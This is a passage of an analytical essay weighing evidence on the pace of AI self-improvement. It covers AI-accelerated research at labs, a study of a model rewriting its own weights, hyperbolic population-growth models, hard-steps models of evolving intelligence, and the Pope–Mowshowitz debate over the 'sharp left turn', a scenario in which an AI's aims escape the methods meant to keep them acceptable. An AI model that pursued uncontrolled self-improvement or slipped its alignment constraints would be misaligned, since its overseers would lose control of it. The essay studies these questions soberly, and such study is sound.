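Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said that it made them about twelve times as productive on average. If research depends only on their productivity, that is hard to reconcile with progress only doubling. AI may have sped up only some of the work. If 55% of it became twelve times faster and the rest did not change, the whole would go about twice as fast. Engelbart's tools may have had a similar limit. But the employees could also be mistaken. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report in May, METR (2026) judged a staff survey weak evidence, partly because its own research had found that people answer such questions unreliably.

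Yudkowsky's theory would lead us to expect a speed-up of this kind, and nobody could have used the speed-up to construct the theory in 2008. But it hardly distinguishes his view from Hanson's, because Hanson had begun the debate by observing that tools which improve other tools contribute to growth, and that especially favourable sets of them can improve quickly for a while. If some speed-up had a 95% chance under Yudkowsky's theory and an 80% chance under Hanson's, the result would favour Yudkowsky's by about 1.2 to 1.

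The new estimate is a better test of numerical forecasts than of the prediction that "things should speed up", which is compatible with all the figures here. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast during the year. Six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its published account of its Claude Opus 5.5 model. The new estimate is evidence against the lower forecasts, but it is not decisive while the choice of tests can bring it down to 1.1.

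Yudkowsky's stronger claim concerned an AI that takes over the whole job of improving itself, and no company has shown that it has one. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026) describes OpenAI's November 2026 report that its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI warned that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks its researchers give the agents. The researchers responsible for the main stage of training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model credited people with every central idea. For the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's AI assistant.

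Smaller experiments have brought an AI closer to working directly on itself, but without the accumulation that makes a search powerful. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a study in which a model edited some of the numbers that store what it has learned. Its best edit raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session began again from the original model, so the gains did not build on one another, just as what Yudkowsky's cat learns is lost when it dies. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of such work, Wen (2026) finds that some systems do keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but finds no proof yet of self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

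Yudkowsky's list from 2008 can still be proved wrong in ways that his account of the past could not. Suppose that AI systems come to supply the central ideas as well as the labour, and understand their own design as well as the best researchers do, yet keep improving at only two or three times the old pace. He could reply that k happened to fall in the narrow range that allows a gradual rise, but he said in advance that this was improbable, and Hanson could fairly hold him to that.

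## Population growth since prehistory: fitting a curve and testing it elsewhere

Yudkowsky's theory left open whether a hundred times as many people would make discoveries a hundred times as fast or only 30% faster. Some economists theorise that twice as many people make discoveries twice as fast, and that the discoveries then support a larger population. This gives an equation for population growth, which anyone can compare with estimates of past populations.

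### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) derives the equation from two assumptions. The first is that a person's chance of inventing something does not depend on the size of the population. Inventing a plough takes the same effort whether a hundred people or a million will use it, so a larger population improves its technology faster. If N is the population and g is each person's inventiveness, technology grows at the rate gN.

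The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that when people have more than they need to live on, their numbers rise until the surplus is gone. Land is limited, so doubling the number of farmers less than doubles the harvest. Suppose output is A × N^α, where A is the level of technology, N is population and α is less than 1. Each person's share, A × N^(α − 1), then stays constant only if population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

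Together these assumptions make the growth rate of population equal to gN/(1 − α). Writing a for g/(1 − α) gives

dN/dt = aN²

Ordinary exponential growth would have N in place of N². To solve the equation, divide both sides by N² and integrate, starting from a population of N₀ at time zero:

1/N = 1/N₀ − at

The right-hand side reaches zero when t = 1/(aN₀), and the population is then infinite. This happens because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. This is called hyperbolic growth.

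### Friday, 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, reached almost the same equation in 1960. They reasoned that crowded animals compete with each other, but humans can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found the curve that fitted them best:

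N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The typical error was about 7%. The curve reaches infinity at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, which the paper's title called "Doomsday". According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not really believe this would happen.

The table compares the formula with the population figures Kremer used up to 1990, and with rounded United Nations figures after that.

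| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

The formula's advance predictions were good for over thirty years, and if anything too low. In 1987 *Science* printed an item headed "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which appears in a list of responses on Umpleby's website. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. Actual population and the formula's predictions diverged around 2000.

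The growth rate departed from the formula before total population did. Under the formula, it should have risen from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. In Kremer's figures, it was 2.0% in the 1960s and had fallen to 1.8% by the 1980s. Total population stayed close to the curve for another decade or so because it had started above the curve.

The 1960 fit showed that population had grown much faster than exponentially, since no constant growth rate could have matched the estimates. It did not show why, because the engineers had chosen three numbers to match the data and many different causes could have produced a similar curve. It also did not show that the causes would continue. Malthus's assumption failed when people who became richer began to have fewer children, though the assumption about inventors may still be true.

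Kremer allows for this in a fuller version of his model, in which population growth rises with income among the poor and falls with income among the rich. Technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so incomes rise and the birth rate drops. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) similarly combines theories of innovation with the fall in birth rates to explain both the long acceleration in world output and 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the richest countries. But economists already knew about the fall in birth rates when they added it to the theory. The best support for adding it comes from separate studies of families, which found that fertility falls as incomes rise.

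### From 1 million BC to 1990

Kremer extended the data back to *Homo erectus* and divided the million years into 37 periods. He then fitted a straight line relating growth in each period to the population at its start. For every extra billion people, annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher. The line passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires, and accounted for 92% of the variation in growth.

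That figure depends heavily on the last few centuries, when growth was fastest. A selection from Kremer's data shows that the early periods fit much less well.

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Annual growth in the period | Growth at 0.52 points per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.07% | 0.004% |
| 500 BC | 100 | 0.14% | 0.05% |
| AD 200 | 190 | 0% | 0.10% |
| AD 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
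| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

After 4000 BC, population grew almost twenty times as fast as the line implies. The error is less than a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year, so it barely affects the overall fit, but it compounds over thousands of years. If population had followed the line from Kremer's figure of 4 million in 10,000 BC, it would have reached about 5 million in 1500, whereas his figure for that year is 425 million.

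Kremer found signs of a break in the pattern around 200 BC. He suggests that before then the population was also growing because people were settling new land and perhaps evolving. He also notes that growth averaged 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.073% from then until 1600, so it did speed up before the Industrial Revolution. But this comparison depends on the starting date. From 4000 BC to AD 1, growth averaged 0.080% a year by his figures, slightly more than in the next sixteen centuries, although the population was far smaller.

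The 1960 paper claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Slate Star Codex's *1960* makes the bolder claim that the trend in economic output would have pointed an ancient Egyptian or Roman economist to the early twenty-first century. Kremer's population figures suggest a much earlier date. They show the population doubling from 50 to 100 million between 1000 and 500 BC. On a hyperbola, the time left until infinity after a doubling equals the time the doubling took, so a Greek economist with these figures should have expected infinite population in about AD 1.

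### Five lands cut off by the sea

In a record of the whole world, it is hard to separate the effect of population from the effects of everything else that increased over the same period. Technology might have sped up because each invention made the next one easier, however many people there were. Kremer uses recent history to argue against this. If population had no effect on technology, then to produce the same population curve, technology would have to improve eight times as fast each time its level doubled. The level roughly doubled after the Second World War, but no such acceleration followed.

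He also compared populations of different sizes at the same date. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If these regions began with similar technology and similar population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

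| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in Kremer's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set a) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | not given |

Kremer ranks the regions' technology in the same order as their size. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and the Tasmanians lacked some of the mainland's tools, including boomerangs and spear-throwers. Flinders Island's population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. If technology were unrelated to population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

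This test is stronger evidence than the curve because Kremer did not use the ranking to choose any number in his equation, and because a theory in which technology speeds up by itself gives no reason to expect the ranking. But Kremer did not predict the ranking in advance. He took his information about Tasmania from Jared Diamond's *Discover* article *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, which had already argued that isolation held back technology there.

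A ranking of four regions can favour a theory over chance by at most 24 to 1, and it favours the theory less over rivals that predict the same order. For example, a larger landmass probably has more plants and animals worth domesticating, which would help its people even if extra inventors made no difference. Flinders Island adds little evidence, because almost any theory would predict that the smallest group was the most likely to die out.

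The archaeological record also shows that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later stopped. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained such losses with a mathematical model, described in Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012). He supposed that the population, about 4,000 in the eighteenth century, at some point became too small to pass on complex skills. His explanation supports the idea that population affects technology, but it conflicts with dN/dt = aN², in which technology and population can only rise. Kremer says he could add a rate at which technology decays, though he thinks it would matter little for the world as a whole.

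The population figures are uncertain too. In the 1830s, one colonist estimated that 20,000 people lived in Tasmania before Europeans arrived, while another estimated 2,000 to 3,000. The higher estimate gives a density of about 0.29 people per square kilometre, more than ten times Kremer's figure for Australia.

In this test, Kremer's model predicts order better than quantities. Kremer had to set the parameter a from the density of the Old World, and the model then underestimated the density of the Americas by a factor of six. The fit also required growth to increase by 3.35 percentage points for every billion people, over six times the 0.52 he had found in the world data. Unlike the wavelength in Worrall's example of sodium light, the value from Kremer's first test does not work in his second, where it would have given the Old World about 0.04 people per square kilometre in 1500.

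Kremer replies that the calculation is very sensitive to the world's population in 10,000 BC. If it was 10 million, as some scholars estimate, instead of 4 million, and the world is treated as a single region, the value needed falls to 0.85, much closer to 0.52. The match between the two tests therefore depends on a population estimate that nobody knows to within a factor of two.

### One accelerating curve or several steady ones

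Hanson read this history differently, which led him to expect another great jump in growth. He set this expectation against Yudkowsky's theory. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes world output as the sum of several quantities, each doubling at its own fixed pace. The economy grows steadily until a faster-growing part becomes large enough to dominate it.

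He fitted four such quantities to 54 data points going back to 2 million BC. Their doubling times were 230,000 years for hunting, 860 for farming, 58 for a phase he found hard to interpret, and 15 for industry. The average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The 58-year phase seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry, so in a second version he replaced it with two numbers that set how abruptly each phase gives way to the next.

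Hanson preferred the second version, in which industry doubles every 6.3 years and overtakes farming in 2020. This implies that world output should have been growing by about 5.5% a year by then, but it grew by 3 to 4% a year in the decade before the pandemic. If the next jump resembled the earlier ones, output would double every one to three weeks afterwards.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, returned to a single accelerating process but added chance. In his model

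growth rate = s × (world output)^B

with random shocks at every moment. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output. Anything above 0 eventually leads to infinity if nothing interrupts it. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC. A comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* gives the resulting forecast as a 50% chance of infinity before 2047. Roodman (2020) does not conclude that growth is bound to continue upwards. He takes the fit to suggest that the human system is unstable, because in a model with limited natural resources the explosion ends in collapse.

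The models differ in how many numbers their authors could adjust.

| Model | Free parameters | What they set |
|---|---|---|
| dN/dt = aN² | 2 | a and the starting population |
| The 1960 formula | 3 | The date of infinity, the scale and the exponent |
| Hanson, four phases | 8 | A size and a doubling time for each phase |
| Hanson, three phases | 8 | The same for each phase, and the abruptness of two changes |
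| Roodman | 4 | s, B, a constant rate of growth or decay, and the size of the shocks |

Hanson's model therefore has more room to overfit. The output figures before modern times come from population estimates, many of which Kremer also used, and an error in one period carries over into the next, so the 54 points are not independent measurements. If they were, the Akaike criterion's penalty for five extra parameters would be small compared with the benefit of cutting the average error from 10% to 1.8%.

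In a reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an essay by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, Roodman argued that nobody can say which curve fits better without first specifying how the errors behave. If the errors can be anything, any curve fits the data perfectly. His own model does specify its errors, so he could check where it fails. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. He accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes.

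Garfinkel doubts that the early figures can support any of these models. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He found that the better archaeological data, if anything, fit hyperbolic growth slightly poorly, and that a single change around the Industrial Revolution explained the evidence at least as well.

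Whether population growth was accelerating before 1500 depends on an uncertain estimate for AD 1. Kremer's main source puts the population that year at 170 million, but he also reprints figures by John Durand, whose range has a midpoint of 300 million. With 170 million, growth was faster in the fifteen centuries after AD 1 than in the ten thousand years before, but with Durand's figures it slowed from 0.043% a year to 0.035%.

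Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed with Garfinkel that the data were doubtful, but argued that they therefore counted neither for nor against the smooth curve. He thought a smooth acceleration was simpler than three separate phases, and noted that growth had clearly accelerated since 1500, a period with better data. Garfinkel answered that the most likely alternative to the hyperbola was an irregular history that no simple curve describes. Christiano's argument gives the hyperbola a reasonable starting probability, but the ancient record can hardly raise it. The slowdown since the 1960s also shows that the same equation need not hold for long.

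### Predicting what is in a closed archive

Economists cannot rerun history, but much historical evidence has yet to be examined. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) propose that historians predict what evidence will show before they look at it. Their group includes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran tournaments in the 1980s and 1990s in which experts made nearly 30,000 forecasts of world events. Experts who relied on one big idea did no better than random guessing, while those who drew on many ideas did slightly better. This gives anyone with a general theory of optimisation a reason to be cautious about its predictions.

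They propose preregistration, in which a historian would publish her predictions, her reasons and her confidence in each before visiting the archive. The British National Archives withhold many government files for twenty years, and historians often know which files exist without knowing what they contain. They also propose a retrodiction tournament, in which organisers collect recently released documents, describe their background to historians who have not seen them, and score the historians' predictions of the contents.

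Scholars already make such predictions without testing them. One historian concluded that Britain's debts to the United States from the First World War no longer mattered by 1940, but archives later showed that the two governments still disagreed about them decades after that. By contrast, the political scientists Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth published in 2000 a list of what they expected Soviet archives to reveal about the end of the Cold War.

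Gill and colleagues report no results from a retrodiction tournament, and they focus mainly on documents rather than growth rates. For economic history, they point to *Predictive Modeling the Past*, a 2025 working paper by Meredith Paker, Judy Stephenson and Patrick Wallis.

The same method could be applied to population. In Hanson's second version, the farming economy grows by about 0.076% a year throughout. The 1960 formula has population growth rising from 0.02% a year in 3000 BC to almost 0.10% in AD 1000. Supporters of each model could write down the probability they give to various growth rates in each millennium before archaeologists date the settlements of a region that nobody has studied. They would also have to agree beforehand on how to estimate population from dated remains. One region would prove little, because wars and droughts would obscure the trend, but twenty might be enough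 to distinguish the models. Christiano doubts that such remains track population reliably when people are changing how they live, which is when the models disagree most.

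## The evolution of human intelligence: what we could not have failed to observe

As far as anyone knows, intelligence like ours has evolved on only one planet, so we have no second case to study, whereas archaeologists can dig in another region. People who theorise about optimisation draw on two facts about how this intelligence evolved. The first is that natural selection produced human brains. The second is that the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, and humans now build cities while chimpanzees still crack nuts with stones.

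The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too, and before long. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as a common argument that human-level AI is feasible.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a gap in the argument from human evolution. Perhaps brains improve along a smooth path, and most planets with life eventually produce something as intelligent as a human. Or perhaps intelligence takes so much luck that it arises on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, anyone who asks which is true lives on a planet where intelligence arose. Their observation that it arose has a probability of 1 under both possibilities, so the likelihood ratio is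 1 and the observation favours neither.

This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because the people gathering the evidence could have observed only some of the possible outcomes. Nobody could have found that intelligence never evolved on their own planet. The problem of old evidence is different, because it can arise even when another outcome could have been observed. For example, astronomers could have found no drift in Mercury's orbit.

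### Ten rooms or a thousand

Not everyone agrees that our existence is uninformative. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

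On the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only one person in a hundred is, so finding yourself there favours heads by 100 to 1. If you also accept the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more people in them, so you should have favoured tails by 100 to 1 before seeing your room number. The two factors cancel, and you should think heads and tails equally likely.

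The choice between them makes an enormous difference to the question about evolution. If we reason by self-sampling alone, our existence tells us nothing about how hard intelligence is to evolve. If we add self-indication, we should multiply the odds that it is easy by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that is how many times more planets would have people like us on them. Someone with overwhelming biological evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve should then still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it isn't. (There is a limit to this. If intelligence usually evolved very quickly, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, so self-indication favours a moderate difficulty over none.)

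Self-indication can override almost any amount of biological evidence, so it ought to have strong support. But one awkward consequence is that anyone who gives even the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many people like us must become certain of it. Philosophers haven't settled whether to accept self-indication, but a reader who wants to judge from the evidence how hard intelligence is to evolve has to set it aside and look for facts that the selection effect doesn't guarantee.

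### Octopuses and crows

An observer is bound to find that intelligence evolved in her own ancestors, but not that it evolved in other lineages on her planet. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system. Yet octopuses have large nervous systems and good memories, and make some use of tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

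Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the value of such cases with echolocation, which human ancestors did not need. If it exists either on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them, finding it on Earth favours the second possibility by 100 to 1. Octopus intelligence is similar evidence against the idea that getting from a worm's nerves to memory and tool use takes extraordinary luck.

Convergent evolution is weaker evidence about what came before and after. Octopuses, crows and humans all inherited nerve cells from one ancestor, and nerve cells may have been very unlikely to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later brains possible. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many animals, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had. An octopus brain might also be a dead end on the way to human intelligence, as a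 chess program might be on the way to a machine that can do other jobs.

No other living species has reached human abilities, but this may not be evidence that the last stretch of their evolution is hard. If the first species to build a technological civilisation usually prevents a second, observers would find themselves alone even where the last stretch was easy. Humans have driven many species extinct, and may have contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals.

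### Darts on a timeline

Nobody can calculate how long evolution typically needs to produce intelligence, but in 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to infer something about it from when humans appeared. He thought this time was unlikely to be similar to the time a planet stays habitable, because biology and the life of a star have little to do with each other. If evolution typically needed far less time, humans should have appeared when the Earth was young. They didn't, so Carter concluded that it typically needs far more. On this view, nearly all planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it does so only just in time.

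Carter supposed that the ancestors of any intelligent species must pass through several "hard steps". His *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines these as steps that are unlikely to happen in the time available. Hanson, who extended the model, compared them to locks that a burglar has one hour to pick by trial and error, some of which would usually take ten or a hundred hours. If we hear only from burglars who opened every lock within the hour, we will find that the hard locks took roughly equal times, about 15 to 20 minutes each. Even a lock that would usually take a million years would look no harder than the other hard locks.

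The mathematics is simple if each step, once possible, has the same tiny chance of happening in any year. Given that such a step did happen within a habitable period of length T, every date in the period is equally likely. The dates of n hard steps are therefore like n darts thrown at random at a line of length T and then read off in order. The darts cut the line into n + 1 pieces, none of which has any reason to be longer on average than another, so

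expected gap = T ÷ (n + 1)

The last piece is the time remaining after intelligence appears. Carter first thought the Earth would stay habitable for about ten billion years, half of which had passed, so he put n at one or two. According to later climate models, only about one billion years remain.

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) provides dates for a worked example. Oceans formed about 4.2 billion years ago, so if complex life has another billion years, the total window T is 5.2 billion years. A remaining gap of one billion years then suggests that n, the number of hard steps, is about 4. The paper considers four candidates for hard steps, and with n = 4 each gap should average 1.04 billion years.

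| Interval | Length (billions of years) |
|---|---|
| Oceans to the first life | 0.4 |
| First life to complex cells, like those of plants and animals | 2.0 |
| Complex cells to sexual reproduction | 0.6 |
| Sexual reproduction to human intelligence | 1.2 |
| Human intelligence to the end of complex life | 1.0 |

Four randomly timed events would on average leave a longest gap of 2.4 billion years and a shortest of 0.2 billion, so the gaps fit the model well. But biologists have some choice about which events to count, and anyone with a long list of candidates can probably find a few that are evenly spaced. John Barrow and Frank Tipler listed ten in 1986, while *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) concentrates on two, the genetic code and symbolic language.

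The time remaining is a better test, because nobody chose it. With n hard steps, the probability that at least a billion years are left is (4.2 ÷ 5.2)ⁿ. This is 81% for one step, 43% for four, 8% for twelve and about one in two billion for a hundred. Our ancestors could have got through a few hard steps by luck, but luck can't have sped up their evolution at every stage.

Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the model can miss one kind of difficulty. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, that most kinds can never lead to human intelligence, and that whichever kind comes first crowds out the rest. Very few planets would then produce intelligence, but on those that did, the dates would look the same as if nothing had been hard.

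### How long the wait might have been

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fix the number of steps and ask how long each would usually take. The dates rule out quick steps but can't be used to distinguish slow steps from astronomically slow ones, as the case of a single step shows. Suppose that intelligence needed just one step, which happened 4.2 billion years into a period of 5.2 billion. Even allowing for our only being able to observe a success, an arrival this late is about 430 times less probable if the typical wait is half a billion years than if it is extremely long. It is 13 times less probable if the typical wait is one billion years. But typical waits of 100 billion years and ten billion billion years give it almost the same probability, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.02.

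Our beliefs about the slow rates therefore depend on our prior beliefs. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues began with typical waits ranging from a bacterium's division time to ten billion billion years, and gave each order of magnitude the same probability. In their four-step model, this prior gave an 18% probability that an Earth-like planet has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. Updating on the dates reduced that probability to 0.03%, and raised the probability that the chance is below one in 10²⁴ from 29% to 89%. A chance that low would make another planet with intelligence unlikely anywhere in the observable universe.

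The fossils account for much of the fall to 0.03%, but the 89% also depends heavily on the upper limit of ten billion billion years, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note. If no step in a three-step model could typically take longer than 40 billion years, there would be a 10% probability that an Earth-like planet has more than a 10% chance of success. They may be right that such a low limit is unreasonable because each step might require a rare combination of many accidents, but that argument is based on biochemistry rather than dates.

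Their model does make advance predictions. Red dwarf stars are more common than stars like the Sun and last about a trillion years, so if their planets were as suitable for life as the Earth is, life would get through the hard steps there far more often and most observers would live there. Since we don't live there, the model implies that red dwarfs' planets are less suitable by a factor of more than 10,000. It also implies that biologists will find no easy route from chemistry to the first life.

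### Waiting for oxygen

Carter had dismissed the idea that intelligence evolves easily because he could think of no reason why it would then have appeared so late. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that geologists have several possible explanations. The best studied is a lack of oxygen. People can't live permanently with much less than 55% of the oxygen in today's air, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of the Earth's history. Complex cells and animals also need some oxygen, and there was almost none for the first half of the Earth's history.

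Defenders of hard steps also cite as evidence that each step seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues argue that this needn't mean the steps were improbable. The first organisms to make a breakthrough may have taken all the available space, or changed the planet so much that no others could repeat it. Others may also have succeeded and then died out without trace. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired the machinery of photosynthesis from captured bacteria only once, until they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done it again about 100 million years ago. It has three known species, compared with half a million of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not have been able to tell from its fossils that it had acquired photosynthesis independently.

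Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter. Their account also needs the rise of oxygen to have been likely, and if it took great luck, there are still hard steps, but they are geological. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which intelligence was impossible until there was enough oxygen and then land animals. This version made faster rates more plausible, but still gave a probability of more than 60% that the chance of success was below one in 10¹². They warned that with enough assumptions, someone could build a model in which every transition was bound to happen exactly when it did, but such a model would only accommodate the timing.

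In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies to Mills and colleagues that roughly three to nine hard steps explain most of the pattern reasonably well, and that fewer would be enough if some of the time was spent waiting for the right conditions. Hard steps and waiting can therefore both be part of the explanation, and a late arrival is likely under either. Better evidence may come from other planets. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, if no step was hard, astronomers should find planets with every kind of atmosphere the Earth has had, including an oxygen-rich one.

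### Six million years from a common ancestor

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asks how much extra ability a mind gains from each further improvement to its design, and uses human ancestry to constrain the answer. He focuses more on what happened once brains began to grow than on whether intelligence was likely to evolve. Human brains are roughly three and a half times as large as those of chimpanzees, and brain tissue uses a great deal of energy. Selection would have stopped enlarging brains once the benefit of extra tissue no longer outweighed the energy it used. But it continued for a couple of million years and produced a species that could do far more than its ancestors. He infers that the returns to better brains did not diminish sharply over this range, and so an AI that works on its own design need not run into a barrier near the human level.

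The hard-steps model lends this argument some support. If there were four hard steps and the last was human intelligence, the other three could have occurred at any time in the previous 4.2 billion years. The chance that any of them occurred in the last six million is about 0.4%. Shulman and Bostrom similarly conclude that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Most of the growth in brain size was therefore probably due to ordinary selection rather than a series of improbable events that we observe only because we exist.

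Selection effects do exaggerate the gap between humans and other species, however. The first species on a planet to study its own origins will be far ahead of the others, since otherwise one of them would have been first. And chimpanzees are our closest living relatives only because the Neanderthals and others in between have died out. The speed of the change is more informative, because we could just as well have found that our ancestors needed a hundred million years. But the speed also has more than one possible explanation. Once our ancestors could talk, individuals may have gained more from being clever, which would have strengthened selection for intelligence. Progress could then have stayed fast even as each improvement became harder to find.

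The main rival explanation is that most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from culture. What a chimpanzee learns is mostly lost when it dies, as with Yudkowsky's cats, but humans pass on what they learn, and each generation adds to it. Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology or accumulate knowledge, so a fairly small change could make a huge difference once evolution began to select for it. Ngo has also stressed culture's role. On this view, humans build cities while chimpanzees use termite sticks mostly because humans have accumulated knowledge over thousands of generations, and a human brain raised without that knowledge might not seem so impressive.

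The loss of bone tools in Tasmania supports this explanation, since the island's people had brains like everyone else's. Culture can't be the only cause, though, because a chimpanzee raised in a human family doesn't learn to read. Human brains had to change in some way before knowledge could build up, and it is still unclear how large that change was.

### Landmines for hubcaps

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, quantifies the effect of culture. The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods that kept its aims acceptable stop working. People who expect it often cite human history, in which evolution produced a learner that soon advanced faster than evolution did.

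Pope supposes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second. Over a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments, while evolution makes one. In other animals, death wipes out nearly all of this learning. If humans pass on even one part in 10,000, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The jump is then fully explained by humans starting to pass on some of what they learned, without assuming that learning systems generally tend to improve suddenly.

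Pope argues that AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training a single large model, rather than running a billion steps of learning, deleting the result and adjusting the design slightly. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it fits landmines as hubcaps, which gives other carmakers no reason to expect their own cars to explode. Pope grants that AI could still progress very fast if AI systems did the research or found their own training data, but he thinks neither would produce as large a jump as culture did.

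His figure of 100,000 is only an illustration. He did not measure the one part in 10,000, and nobody knows how to compare one adjustment of a brain with one generation of selection. If the fraction were one in a billion, culture would be barely faster than genes. The calculation can therefore fit almost any speed history might have shown. Still, it is very plausible that a species that keeps its knowledge will progress faster than one that loses it, which is the calculation's main point.

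Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, asking us to imagine that civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years. He argues that we would surely have taken this as a sign that AI would develop gradually too, so our actual history must be some evidence that it won't. His imagined history also has different human desires, which raise separate questions. He also thinks that AI systems which do AI research would closely parallel humans who teach other humans. Engineers can now study such systems directly, as METR did at Anthropic, and don't have to make inferences about them from our ancestors.

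Pope replied that those who cite human history assume the jump was almost certain if there is a general tendency to sudden gains and almost impossible if there isn't. He thought it was almost certain in both cases, because culture would have caused it anyway, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the jump favours neither view. He considered Mowshowitz's slow history close to impossible and said it would contradict nearly all of his own models. Mowshowitz agreed that nobody should cite the jump as evidence if it was that likely either way, but he doubted that most people would have found it so obvious before they knew the result.

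They are closer than they seem. Suppose the jump had a 99% chance of happening if there is a general tendency and a 90% chance if there isn't.

| History | Probability with a general tendency | Probability without one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
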